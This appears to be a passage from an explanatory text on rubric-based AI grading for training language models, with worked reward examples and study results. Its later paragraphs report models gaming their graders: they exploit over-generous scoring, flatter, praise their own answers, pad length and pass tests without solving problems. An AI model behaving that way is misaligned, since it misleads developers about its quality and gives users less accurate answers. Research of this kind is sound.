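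For more open questions, developers can give an AI grader a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should do. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question, guided by a reference answer. In one version of their method, the grader marks each item as met or not met, and the reward is the weight of the items met divided by the total weight of all the items.

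Suppose someone asks how to treat a cold:

| Item | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends rest and fluids | 1.0 | Yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | 0.7 | No |
| Mentions how long a cold lasts | 0.3 | Yes |
| Avoids recommending antibiotics | 0.9 | Yes |

The reward is:

(1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9 ≈ 0.76

A checkable reward is the same thing with only one item, such as "gives the correct number".

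The version that worked best showed the grader the whole rubric and asked for a single score from 1 to 10. Ziegler's group had given up on that scale in 2019 because human labellers used it inconsistently. Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of producing the score by training models on medical questions and testing them on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors:

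| How the AI grader scored from 1 to 10 | HealthBench result |
|---|---|
| Without guidance | 23.9% |
| Against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| With a rubric written by a person | 34.8% |
| With a rubric written by AI from a reference answer | 35.9% |

All four rewards were scores, so the differences come from the guidance the grader received. HealthBench also uses rubrics, which may have favoured the models trained on them. But rubric training also beat unguided scoring by a smaller margin on a multiple-choice science test.

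*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone.

The grader scores one answer at a time, but training makes these scores partly relative. Gunjal and colleagues, and the researchers who later studied how models exploit rubrics, used Group Relative Policy Optimization, an algorithm that generates several answers to the same question and compares each score with the group's average. If four answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the average is 0.75, so training makes the first two more likely and the others less likely. If the grader scored every answer 0.1 too high, each answer's difference from the average would stay the same.

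### Tireless graders with faults of their own

AI grading is cheap. In an experiment described in *Autorubric* (2026), grading for 50 steps of training cost about $12. At 32 questions a step and eight answers to each, that paid for:

50 × 32 × 8 = 12,800 answers

A person who spent one minute on each answer would need more than 200 hours. The grader also scores every answer, so developers don't have to decide what a missing score means. Delays in scoring don't matter, because the program records which answer each score belongs to and training can wait for it. And a grader that the developers leave unchanged doesn't become stricter as the model improves, which live trainers may do.

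The grader's mistakes can still become more harmful as training goes on. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B), then checked the results with a panel of three more capable models. The panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, though it can also make mistakes.

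They first tested a range of possible graders. The five they describe most fully were all too generous, giving undeserved credit more often than they withheld deserved credit. On science questions, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in 19.8% of its judgements and wrongly withheld it in 4.4%. Measuring scores against a group average would not fully remove this generosity, because it varied between answers. The most common mistake was to give full credit when an answer met only one of two requirements in the same item, and a model can learn to write answers that exploit this.

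The researchers looked at the items for which each model had newly earned credit since the previous check. In training on medical questions, the whole panel rejected 39% of the items newly credited by the weak grader early on and 65% by the end. The weak grader's scores kept rising, but the model's HealthBench result peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of newly credited items and this share showed no upward trend. The HealthBench result was still improving when training ended.

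This resembles what happened when Gao's group trained language models too hard against a reward model fitted to comparisons. The reward model hadn't changed, but the language models produced more and more of the answers that it scored wrongly. According to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained with rubrics can learn to flatter, praise their own answers or write at unnecessary length. Models trained with checkable rewards are more likely to exploit gaps in the rules, for example by passing a program's tests without solving the problem.

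A better grader can't make up for a rubric that leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even with the stronger grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges working without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. An answer could satisfy many rubric items just by mentioning something, so a model could earn more points by saying more.
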